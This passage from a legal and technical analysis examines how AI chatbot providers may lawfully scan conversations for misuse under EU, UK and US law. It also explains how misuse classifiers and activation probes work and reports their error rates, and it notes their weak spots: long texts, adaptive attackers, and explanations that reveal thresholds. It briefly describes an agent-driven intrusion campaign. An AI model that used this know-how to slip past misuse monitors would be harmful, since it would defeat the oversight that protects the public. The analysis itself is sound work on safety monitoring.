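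The European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) is much stricter than anything that currently applies to chatbots. Before using a scanning technology, a company must carry out an impact assessment and consult its data protection regulator, though companies that were already scanning have some months to do so. A person must confirm any suspected grooming or previously unknown abuse material before the company reports it. The company can keep the data for at most 12 months and must publish its error rates every year. Software that scans text must be unable to work out the substance of a message and may only detect patterns that point to possible abuse.

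A misuse classifier for weapons or planned violence would probably fail that last condition, because it scores what the user is asking for. The exemption also covers only child sexual abuse, so a messaging company that wanted to search private messages for bomb plots would need consent or a national law. The regulation lifts the confidentiality rule but states that it does not provide a legal ground for processing personal data, so a company relying on the exemption still needs a basis in Article 6 of the GDPR.

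The permanent law is still under negotiation. In June, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) described the central dispute as whether to let services scan all users voluntarily or make them scan suspects. The sixth round of talks, in late September, ended without agreement on private chats (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). By late November the negotiators had provisionally left out encrypted content, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), but Parliament still insisted on targeted scanning approved by a judge. The Commission and the member states disagreed. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) described apparent plans to bypass Parliament's negotiating team. On 2 December the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes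 abuse images, urged the Irish government, which chairs the Council, to get a deal "without delay" (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). The next round is due on 8 December.

In the EU, only data protection law now governs chatbot providers' scans, roughly as it did for messaging companies before December 2020. If the EU widened the telecoms code's definition to include conversations with machines, providers would need a similar exemption for every kind of misuse they look for.

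### Wiretap law in the United States

The federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intercept the contents of an electronic communication, but it exempts anyone who is a party to the communication or has the consent of one party. The exemption does not apply if the interception is for the purpose of committing a crime or a civil wrong.

Prompts are very likely communications in this sense. Pfefferkorn (2026) points out in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that American courts have treated the data passing between a browser and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years, even though one party is a computer. On that reasoning, both the prompts and the model's replies are "contents". Pfefferkorn writes about the Stored Communications Act and the warrants that police need, but that act takes its definitions from the Wiretap Act.

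The website comparison also helps the provider, because if a chat is a communication between the user and the provider's server, the provider is a party to it and may scan it. A federal appeals court reasoned this way in 2015 about advertising companies that received web requests directly from people's browsers. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) likewise describes the provider as a party to the conversation.

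Pfefferkorn also quotes the surveillance lawyers Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who argue that a prompt counts as content "even if there is no second party or communicant". On this theory the provider's position is less secure, because it cannot be a second party and would have to rely on the user's consent through the terms of service, or on a separate exception for companies that protect their own service. For text already in storage, the Stored Communications Act exempts access authorised by the company providing the service. A provider that monitors its own consumer chatbot therefore faces little risk under federal law, whichever theory is right.

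California is riskier, because its Invasion of Privacy Act requires the consent of everyone in the conversation. Legislators passed it in 1967 with telephone taps in mind. Conroy, Hamann and Pardee describe in *Cos. Must Address Growing Chatbot Class Action Risk* how claimants have used two of its sections to sue over chatbots. Section 631(a) covers reading a communication in transit, and section 632.7 covers recording calls that involve a mobile or cordless phone. Claimants can seek $5,000 per violation without proving financial loss, so a class action over an ordinary customer service line can become very expensive.

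Courts accept that a party cannot eavesdrop on its own conversation, so these suits usually focus on the AI vendor behind a business. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned the customer service lines of companies including Verizon and Hulu, which used Google's AI, alleged that the software first answered as a virtual agent and then kept listening, transcribing and suggesting replies after a human took over. Google argued that it had only supplied a tool to its business customers. In February 2025 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case, because Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its models. At that stage, the plaintiffs did not have to show that it had done so.

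Other judges have asked whether the vendor actually used the data for its own purposes. Epstein Becker Green's *Frances Green and Megan Archibald Co-Author Article in New York Law Journal* describes the courts as split and notes that in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies*, a federal court let wiretapping claims proceed against the maker of an AI voice assistant.

The capability test creates a problem for a provider whose model runs inside another company's assistant. Even if the provider promises never to train on the conversations, it arguably uses them for its own purposes if it keeps them for 30 days and checks them against its own usage rules. The GDPR raises a similar problem, because a processor that monitors for its own purposes may become a controller. The provider can reasonably reply that screening messages to protect the service differs from exploiting them commercially, and that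 scanning a message that has already arrived does not read it "in transit". *Ambriz* concerned product improvement and settles neither point.

Businesses can reduce the risk by telling customers, before the first message, that an outside AI company will process and may check the conversation. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ*, which Green and Archibald see as the start of this wave of suits, the court held that consent was invalid when the website obtained it after starting to collect data.

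### Laws on the most capable models

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required these providers to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The article does not mention users' conversations, but it covers risks that arise from use, so a provider's duties continue after it releases the model.

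The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way of complying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The chapter requires signatories to deal with four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. Its examples of safety measures include monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs, filtering training data, and teaching the model to refuse. Signatories must also monitor a model after release, for example through user feedback, rewards for finding flaws, privacy-preserving logging, and collecting information about breaches of the usage rules.

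Signatories may choose among these measures, so the code does not require them to scan every chat. But a company that offers a model able to help with biological weapons would find it hard to explain to the Commission why it made no attempt to detect such use. The code therefore puts pressure on providers to monitor conversations, with little guidance on how much they need to read or keep.

The duty to report serious incidents adds to this pressure. When a model is involved in a person's death, signatories must send a first report within ten days of learning of its involvement. They can learn of incidents from the police or the news without scanning, but a provider that had deleted the conversation would struggle to establish what its model had contributed. A blocked request for a nerve agent recipe would not normally be a serious incident, because the definition depends on actual harm.

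California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, works in a similar way. Developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The act does not require them to scan conversations either, but they must follow the framework they publish or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that promises in its framework to run misuse classifiers therefore has to run them, although it can revise that promise.

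### Suicide, child abuse images and the duty to look

SB 243, another California law in force since January 2026, comes closest to requiring a scan. It applies to companion chatbots, which hold human-like conversations and can meet a user's social needs, and excludes tools used only for purposes such as customer service. An operator must have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing suicide and self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, it must also report the number of referrals each year.

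An operator cannot make those referrals without recognising what the user has said, so SB 243 effectively requires some form of automatic detection. The model, or a small classifier next to it, can detect the statement within the conversation and display a helpline number, and the company then needs to keep only a count. The annual reports must not contain personal information about users. SB 243 does not support having staff read the conversation or keeping it for years.

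Under federal law (18 USC 2258A), an online service that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit clearing house for such reports. A large service that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined $850,000 for a first failure. The section explicitly does not require a provider to monitor users or search for such material.

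Congress had a constitutional reason for not requiring companies to search. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, and a company that searches on the government's orders may count as its agent. Defendants could then try to have the evidence thrown out. Keeping searches voluntary protects later prosecutions, but a company that never searches will have little to report. OpenAI voluntarily scans uploaded images. If Pfefferkorn is right that AI companies provide communications or remote computing services under federal law, the reporting duty applies to them as it does to email companies.

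### What the Digital Services Act asks of ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) calls this a first for an AI chatbot. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, the Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" because it can search the web among other things, and that it therefore meets the definition of a search engine. By January 2027 OpenAI must start assessing the service's systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content, and take reasonable and proportionate steps against them. It must also submit to independent audits.

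It is unclear how far these duties reach into ordinary chats, which often involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network, not its messaging. They add that the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. A deeper difficulty is that the DSA regulates intermediaries, which carry or store what other people provide, whereas a model writes its own answers. Hogan Lovells had earlier called the status of AI agents under the DSA uncertain for much the same reason.

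Even where the DSA applies, it cannot create a duty to scan everything. Under Article 8, authorities may not impose on intermediaries a general obligation to monitor what they transmit or store, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. More targeted orders are possible. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek* (C-18/18), a 2019 case under an earlier version of the ban, the Court of Justice allowed a national court to order Facebook to remove posts identical or equivalent to one already declared illegal. An order to check all of ChatGPT's conversations for planned crimes would be much closer to what Article 8 forbids.

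Article 8 of the DSA restricts governments and leaves a provider free to scan on its own initiative, subject to the GDPR. It also covers only intermediary services. If the chat function turns out not to be one, Article 8 would not prevent a member state from ordering the scanning of chats, though the order would still have to comply with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

### Whether any of these laws is a legal obligation under the GDPR

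If a provider could base a scan on a legal obligation under Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR, it would not need to pass the balancing test, and users would have no right to object. But under Article 6(3), the obligation must come from EU or member state law, so an American statute does not qualify. A provider that reports a Belgian user's upload to the American clearing house because Section 2258A requires it therefore needs another legal basis.

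| Law | Does it order the scanning of conversations? | What it requires | Legal obligation under the GDPR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | No | Risk mitigation and incident reports | For incident reports, but hardly for scanning |
| Code of Practice | No, but lists it as an option | Monitoring after release, by a method the signatory chooses | No, because signing is voluntary |
| SB 53 | No | A published risk framework and incident reports | No, Californian law |
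| SB 243 | In effect, for suicidal statements | Crisis referrals and yearly counts | No, Californian law |
| 18 USC 2258A | No, and it says so | Reports of known abuse material | No, US federal law |
| Digital Services Act | No, and Article 8 bars a general duty | Risk assessment and mitigation by the largest services | Not for general scanning |
| Regulation 2026/1881 | No, it permits scanning for child abuse | Safeguards for companies that choose to scan | No, by its own terms |

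Article 55 of the AI Act is the strongest candidate for a law that requires scanning. It is binding EU law and serves an obvious public interest. Under a recital to the GDPR, one law can support several processing operations without describing each. A provider could argue that it cannot realistically mitigate the risk of biological weapons on a public chatbot without looking at what users ask.

The weakness of this argument is that the provider decides so much for itself. In a 2014 opinion, the EU's data protection regulators said that a legal obligation must be clear about the processing it requires and must not leave the controller undue discretion. Under Article 55, the provider chooses the categories of misuse, the thresholds, the storage period and whether to use a classifier at all. If such an obligation were enough, a company could widen it by listing more risks. The AI Act also states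 that it does not affect the GDPR.

Once a provider knows of a serious incident, Article 55 requires it to document the facts and report them to the EU's AI Office. The provider can rely on legal obligation as its basis for processing the personal data this requires, but it still needs to rely on legitimate interests for the scan that might have uncovered the incident.

A more specific order could create a definite obligation. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to take mitigation measures if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. If the Commission demanded a classifier for a named threat on a named model, the provider would have little discretion. Parliament's version of the permanent child abuse law would also create a definite obligation for the services it covers, because it would make scanning of suspects compulsory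 once a judge approved it.

Neither would solve the problem with sensitive data, because Article 9 has no general exception for legal obligations. The law behind the order would also have to meet the requirements of the substantial public interest exception.

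## Automated classifiers and the rules on automated decisions

Whichever legal basis a provider uses, software makes the first assessment of each message, and some of those assessments are wrong. The error rate affects whether the scan counts as necessary and whether the provider's records are accurate. If the provider lets the software decide what happens to the user, Article 22 of the GDPR may prohibit that.

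### How text classifiers and probes work

A text classifier takes the text of a conversation and returns a score or a yes-or-no label. One common kind is a second language model, which the provider gives a description of the forbidden category followed by the conversation. Software then extracts the verdict from the model's answer. This is accurate but expensive. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every exchange with a comparably capable model could double the cost of running the service.

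An activation probe is much cheaper because it reuses calculations that the chatbot has already made. A language model converts each token, a word or part of a word, into a long list of numbers called activations, and recalculates that list in layer after layer before it produces the next token. The probe takes in the activations from one or more of these layers and returns a score. In the simplest design, a linear probe, the score is:

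score = σ(average of w·x over all tokens + b)

Here x is the list of activations for one token, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Engineers find the weights by training the probe on conversations labelled harmful or harmless. They then choose the threshold for flagging.

A score of 0.9 means that the text resembles the harmful training examples. It can't be read as a 90% chance that the user is dangerous, because harmful conversations are usually far more common in the training examples than in real traffic.

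Averaging can also miss a dangerous sentence in a very long document, because one sentence barely changes the average. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts performed poorly on long ones. Their improved designs use the highest-scoring passages rather than an average. Their best probes roughly matched Gemini models used as text classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

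They also tested a cascade, which combines the two methods. It lets a message through if the probe's score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and sends the cases in between to a language model. When the language model handled about 8% of the prompts, the cascade made fewer errors than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google has used these findings in the probes it runs on Gemini. None of the techniques did much to stop attackers who keep changing their approach until something works.

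One privacy advantage of a probe is that it can score a message while the chatbot is processing it, so the provider does not need to copy the text to another system.

### The Iris Cyber Probe and its error rates

In November 2026, researchers at the AI company Reflection AI published results for the Iris Cyber Probe, which monitors conversations with the company's Beam model for cyberattacks. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the probe, which has about 350,000 trainable parameters, far fewer than the model it monitors. It takes 5,120 activations per token from a single layer of the model and keeps a running memory of the conversation, so each new score also reflects earlier messages. The score can rise at a harmful request and fall when the model refuses.

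The team trained the probe on 52,387 conversations, most of them long exchanges in which Beam or another model used software tools. They divided the conversations into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation, and used a language model to label about a million chunks as harmful or harmless. Some conversations came from an automated attacker and some from outside vendors, but more than half were what the team calls deployment data. If that data includes real users' conversations, the compatibility test for reusing chats applies to training the probe.

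In the main test, the researchers set the alert threshold so that the probe would flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set, which is separate data used for tuning. On new test data, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, while a text monitor based on Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, detected 72.7%. Much of this advantage comes from finding exactly where the harm occurs. When the researchers counted whole conversations, the probe caught 94.1% of the harmful ones and the text monitor caught 92.6%. The larger gap on chunks matters to a provider that wants to cut off a dangerous answer midway, but the two methods are almost equally good for deciding which accounts to flag.

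The probe reduced Beam's output by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users when it ran on an extra graphics processor, and by 4.8% when it shared one with the model. Computing demands are therefore no longer a strong reason to check only a sample of conversations.

False flags are a bigger problem, and how often they occur depends on the setting and on who uses the service. The researchers also tried a stricter setting, which allowed the probe to flag at most 1% of harmless validation conversations.

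| Test material | Harmful items caught, 5% setting | Harmless items flagged, 5% setting | Harmful items caught, 1% setting | Harmless items flagged, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test set, whole conversations | 94.1% | 5.44% | 80.2% | 0.98% |
| Single cybersecurity requests | 78.7% | 5.73% | 67.6% | 2.00% |
| Ordinary coding sessions, all harmless | – | 0.56% | – | 0.09% |

At the stricter setting, the probe flagged 2% of harmless cybersecurity requests but less than 0.1% of ordinary coding sessions. An average over all users would hide how much more often security professionals are flagged. At the same setting, the Kimi K3 monitor flagged only 0.13% of the harmless single requests, but it missed more of the harmful ones than the probe did.

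The researchers also replayed attacks that had already got past Beam's other safeguards. At the 5% setting, the share of all attack attempts that succeeded without a flag fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. Because the attackers had not been able to adapt to the probe, it would probably do worse in a real deployment.

Anthropic's researchers have reported low rates of mistaken blocking on real traffic, nearly all of which is harmless. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that text classifiers trained to stop weapons questions increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reduced the refusal rate to 0.05% with a system that includes a probe.

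### Why most flags are wrong

Even a false-flag rate of 0.1% produces mostly false flags when the danger is rare. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that 100 of 10 million conversations are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 93% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It produces 93 true flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. The general formula is:

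share of flags that are correct = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

In this formula, p is the share of conversations that are dangerous, d is the detection rate and f is the false-flag rate. When p is one in 100,000, better detection barely raises the share of flags that are correct. Even if a classifier caught all 100 dangerous conversations, less than 1% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false-flag rate to 0.01% instead would raise that share to about 8.5%.

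The example also assumes a more accurate classifier than the Iris results show. At the setting that caught about 93% of harmful chunks, that probe flagged 5.44% of harmless test conversations, which would mean about 544,000 false positives in 10 million. Its 0.09% false-positive rate came from ordinary coding sessions at the stricter setting, which caught about 80% of harmful conversations in the main test set.

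A second stage makes the flags much more accurate. Suppose a larger model checks every flag and keeps 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. About 84 true flags and 100 false ones remain, so about 46% are now correct. However, the system misses 16 of the 100 dangerous conversations instead of seven. The 1% figure may also be optimistic, because the only harmless conversations the second model checks are those the first misclassified as dangerous. If both models were trained on similar data, they may both wrongly flag a toxicologist's conversation.

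These figures affect the necessity test under legitimate interests. The second stage might reduce the number of harmless conversations that staff open from about 10,000 to about 100. A provider that could add such a stage cheaply would struggle to justify sending every flag to its staff. It could reply that the second stage misses nine of the dangerous conversations, and that one missed biological attack would be far worse than thousands of unnecessary readings. That argument is serious when the flags concern biological weapons but weak when they concern scam messages. The scan itself can still be necessary even if few of its flags are correct, because without it the provider would have to find 100 conversations among 10 million.

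The figures also matter for the accuracy principle, because a label such as "suspected chemical weapons user" would be unfounded for more than 99% of the people flagged at the first stage. A provider should therefore record only the score and the classifier that produced it, and correct the entry when a reviewer dismisses the flag.

If the provider banned everyone whose conversation passed both stages, more than half of the bans in this example would be mistakes. That is a strong reason for human review before a ban, apart from any requirement in Article 22.

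### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In the leading case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (SCHUFA, C-634/21, 2023), which concerned credit scores, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held that three conditions must all be met: a decision, solely automated processing, and a legal or similarly significant effect. It also treated the article as a prohibition in principle, so a breach does not depend on the user complaining.

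The Court interpreted "decision" broadly. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court found that the score was a decision, because the lender drew strongly on it and an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, neither company would have had to explain the score, since the agency had not refused the loan and the lender did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

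A provider that sends misuse scores to a business customer is in a similar position to SCHUFA if the customer suspends nearly every user with a high score. The provider could not avoid Article 22 by arguing that the customer made the final decision. The comparison is weaker when one company both calculates the score and decides what to do, because responsibility is not divided between two companies. In that case, the question is whether the company's staff really take part in the decision.

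Dutch courts examined this in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe the first judgments, from March 2021. The Amsterdam District Court ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. In the case about deactivated Uber drivers, the court accepted Uber's account that employees had reviewed the suspected fraud.

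The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined human involvement more closely in April 2023. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that, according to Uber, software had first detected signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of its risk team had then made the final decision under internal protocols. The court still found that the bans on three drivers were solely automated, because Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the outcome. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber had not shown that their work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court accepted that a human had been involved in the case of a fourth driver, whom Uber had interviewed before closing the account.

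To satisfy this test, an AI provider would need records showing what the reviewer looked at and how often reviewers reject the software's suggestion. Just saying that a person approves each ban is not enough. Interviewing the user first would be strong evidence, but the ruling does not require it, and a provider may have good reasons not to warn someone who seems to be preparing an attack.

The final condition concerns effects. The Court of Appeal found that the bans significantly affected the drivers because they could no longer work through the app, and that ending their agreements also had legal consequences. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over similar decisions. The French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the fine covered temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent suspensions for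 low ratings. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the fine concerned Uber's practices between 2018 and 2022, and the company said it would appeal.

Article 22(2) allows solely automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person has given explicit consent. If the provider relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22(4) prohibits basing any of these decisions on special categories of data, such as health data, without explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

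### A refusal, a weaker model, a ban and a flag

Article 22 very probably does not apply when a chatbot refuses to tell the man in Ghent how much pesticide would make an adult ill. The refusal may count as a decision under the CJEU's broad definition, and no person takes part in it, but it does not change the man's legal position. He can rephrase the question or look up the answer elsewhere. Repeated refusals could matter more to a self-employed security tester who depends on the tool, especially since the Iris probe flagged harmless security requests much more often than ordinary coding. Even then, the tester would have to show a serious effect on their work.

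The provider could instead send suspicious questions to a weaker model, which can still answer but is less capable on dangerous subjects. For a single message, this affects the user even less than a refusal. But moving the whole account to the weaker model for months comes close to changing the contract, particularly if the user pays for the stronger one, and a regulator could reasonably treat it as a legal or significant effect. Making the switch secretly would also breach the general duty of transparency, and the user could not contest a restriction they did not know about.

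An automatic ban is the clearest case for applying Article 22. A permanent ban ends the user's contract, which is a legal effect. The cancellation of a contract is an example in the EU regulators' guidelines on automated decisions. A provider might argue that the effect is not significant because a chatbot user, unlike an Uber driver, can open an account with a competitor the same afternoon. That argument doesn't address the legal effect of a permanent ban, but it is more convincing for a short suspension of a free account.

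The exceptions don't help much with bans either. To rely on the contract exception, the provider would have to show that it needs to make the decision automatically. In the illustrative example, a small team could review the 184 flags that remain from 10 million conversations. The provider would have a stronger case for automatically banning thousands of fake accounts that send scams in bulk. Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions automated decisions that prevent fraud or protect the security of a service, but only where a law expressly authorises them. Neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act authorises automatic bans for misuse of a chatbot. Explicit consent has the same weaknesses here as for scanning.

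If a classifier scored the man's threat level partly from his mention of depression, the provider would also need to satisfy Article 22(4), which restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data. Under the narrower reading of Article 9, this requirement would not apply to a classifier that relied only on the pesticide question.

A provider can block answers without closing the account if it fears that waiting for a reviewer would endanger the public, as when someone is asking for help with a nerve agent. Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch authority, said of Uber that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. If regulators apply that view to AI providers, an appeal after an automatic ban will not be enough to make the ban lawful.

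Passing a flag to a reviewer does not usually fall under Article 22, because the only thing that has happened to the user so far is that someone has read the conversation. Under SCHUFA, this could change if reviewers approve nearly every flag, because the classifier has then in effect made the decision. The approval rate is a practical check for this. In the base-rate example, about 46% of flags are correct, so a careful reviewer should reject more than half of them. An approval rate of 98% would mean that either the classifier is very accurate or the reviewers are not reading the conversations properly.

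### Explanations, appeals and the risk of teaching evasion

When a decision falls under Article 22, Article 15 gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The CJEU held that this right entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula would not be enough.

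Probes make automated bans harder to explain. The provider can tell a banned user which message raised the score, but it may not be able to say in plain language why a pattern in 5,120 numbers indicates harm. The Court stated that the complexity of the operations does not relieve a company of its duty to explain. A provider that bans people automatically based on a probe therefore needs some way to explain the result in plain language, perhaps by having a language model or a reviewer relate the flagged passage to a written rule.

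Providers worry that such explanations will teach people to avoid detection. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone to what extent different data would have changed the result. This does no harm when a loan applicant learns that a higher income would have improved the score, but a user who learns that a question about poison would have passed without one particular phrase knows how to reword the next attempt. By sharing such explanations online, people could gradually work out the threshold.

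Uber made the same argument about its fraud detection, but the Court of Appeal held that it did not justify telling the drivers nothing. Uber had not argued that a complete refusal was necessary and proportionate to protect its trade secrets. In the parallel case against Ola, drivers had asked about a "fraud probability score", among other things, according to WageIndicator. IViR's *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court’s Uber & Ola rulings* reports that the court recognised their right to meaningful information about the logic of fraud detection, among other systems. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that Uber did not comply with the April ruling and became liable for €584,000 in penalty payments, plus €4,000 for each further day.

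An explanation can be useful without revealing much. The provider could identify the conversation and the rule, and say that it took the user's questions as an attempt to obtain a poison for use against a person. The man in Ghent could then reply that his child had found the bottle. He would not need to know the threshold or the exact phrase that raised the score. A determined attacker also learns a good deal without any explanation, by rewording requests and watching which ones the system blocks.

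Secrecy still has some value, because trial and error takes time and may expose the attacker to detection. If a provider believes that the required explanation contains trade secrets, the CJEU requires it to give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot automatically exclude the right to this information whenever a trade secret is involved. The judgment concerned trade secrets and other people's data, so it is less clear how the procedure would apply to a detection method that a provider keeps secret only for public safety. Article 15 has no general exception for security. The case for withholding detail is strongest for weapons that could kill large numbers of people, because even a small clue might help a capable attacker.

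A decision that receives meaningful human review falls outside Article 22, so the user loses the clear right to an explanation under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Someone banned after careful review may be entitled to know less about the classifier than someone banned automatically. The ordinary right of access still covers personal data such as scores and reviewers' notes, subject to the rights of others, and the provider must still treat the user fairly. A sensible provider would give the same basic reasons in both cases.

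An appeal needs safeguards similar to those of the original review. BDK Advokati stresses that the person who intervenes must have the competence and authority to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Running the same classifier again would repeat the mistake. The reviewer also needs to see the conversation, which is a problem when the provider cannot access it.

### New rules in the UK and a proposed change in the EU

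The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026 and are generally more permissive than the EU rule. Like the EU rule, they cover decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and requires anyone assessing that involvement to consider how far profiling produced the decision.

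The UK's Article 22B no longer limits most automated decisions to the three situations in the EU's version. A provider relying on ordinary legitimate interests can therefore ban a UK user automatically if it meets the safeguards in Article 22C, which require it to give the user information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Offering human review only on appeal, after the ban, can therefore be enough in the UK, though it probably isn't in the EU.

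Two restrictions in Article 22B still matter for misuse monitoring. First, a provider may not make a solely automated significant decision based even partly on special categories of data unless the user has explicitly consented or two conditions are met: the decision is necessary for a contract or is required or permitted by law, and a substantial public interest condition applies. A ban that relied on a user's mention of depression could easily fail this test. Second, a provider may not make a solely automated significant decision if the processing behind it relies even partly on recognised legitimate interests, the new UK legal basis that lets a provider scan for crime without a balancing test. The provider can use this basis to find a suspected poisoner, but a person must then be meaningfully involved in any decision to ban that user.

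Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement or a similarly significant effect. Ministers could use this power to clarify AI providers' legal position or to reduce users' protection. The UK regulator's guidance on content moderation covers some of the practical questions.

In the EU, the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would make a smaller change to Article 22. It would replace the "right not to be subject to" automated decisions with a list of the situations where they are allowed. The situations would stay the same, but the contract exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". A company would no longer lose the exception just because a person could have made the same decision.

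This would answer the objection that a small team could review the 184 flags. The provider would still have to show that the ban was necessary for its contract with the user, which is about as hard as showing that the scan was necessary. A bank has to decide whether a borrower is creditworthy before it can grant a loan, but a provider can answer most users' questions without ever deciding whether to ban them. The restriction on sensitive data in Article 22(4) would also remain under the Commission's proposal.

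## How long conversations may be kept

Reviewers can check a flag, and users can contest a ban, only if the conversation still exists, which is a good reason to keep the few conversations that lead to a decision. Providers also store conversations that no classifier flagged, on the grounds that some misuse becomes visible only later. The GDPR allows them to keep these conversations for as long as their purpose requires, and each provider has to work out how long that is.

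### Misuse spread over several conversations

In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Together, the questions may be preparation for a break-in, but they may also be a systems administrator's routine work. Linking conversations can therefore produce new false flags as well as new true ones.

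Cross-session detection begins with the scores that classifiers give to single requests. Software then groups requests that seem related, usually because they come from the same account or from accounts that appear connected. A classifier or language model looks for a pattern in each group over a rolling window, such as the last 30 days. Older requests drop out of the window every day, so if an attack lasts longer than the window, the system no longer examines its earliest requests.

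With a longer window, the provider also learns more about everybody else. The man in Ghent asked about the car park and the pesticide on the same evening, so the provider could connect the two questions by keeping conversations for one day. If it kept them for 30 days, it would also have whatever else he wrote that month about his health, family and search for work.

Stolen credentials are the clearest case for comparing requests over time. An API key is a secret string that identifies a customer's software to the provider, so a thief who has the key looks like the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes such thefts as difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. If a payroll company's software has summarised invoices for months and then starts probing other companies' networks, the change is a sign that the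 key was stolen. The provider can see the change only if it knows what the customer's earlier traffic looked like, but it may not need the old text. A record of request times, volumes and task types could be enough.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make the problem worse because one attacker can use them to run many sessions at once. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation, covered in Anthropic's September threat report, that targeted roughly 50 organisations. One agent delegated parts of the attack to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The case shows that such attacks happen, but not how many days of stored text it took to find this one.

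### The missing measurements

Little public evidence exists on how much detection improves when conversations are kept longer. Providers have mostly published individual cases, whose dates give only rough hints. Anthropic's November 2025 account of a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign says the company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days mapping it. Its August 2025 threat report describes a criminal who used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations in about a month. Both cases suggest that a few weeks of history help investigators.

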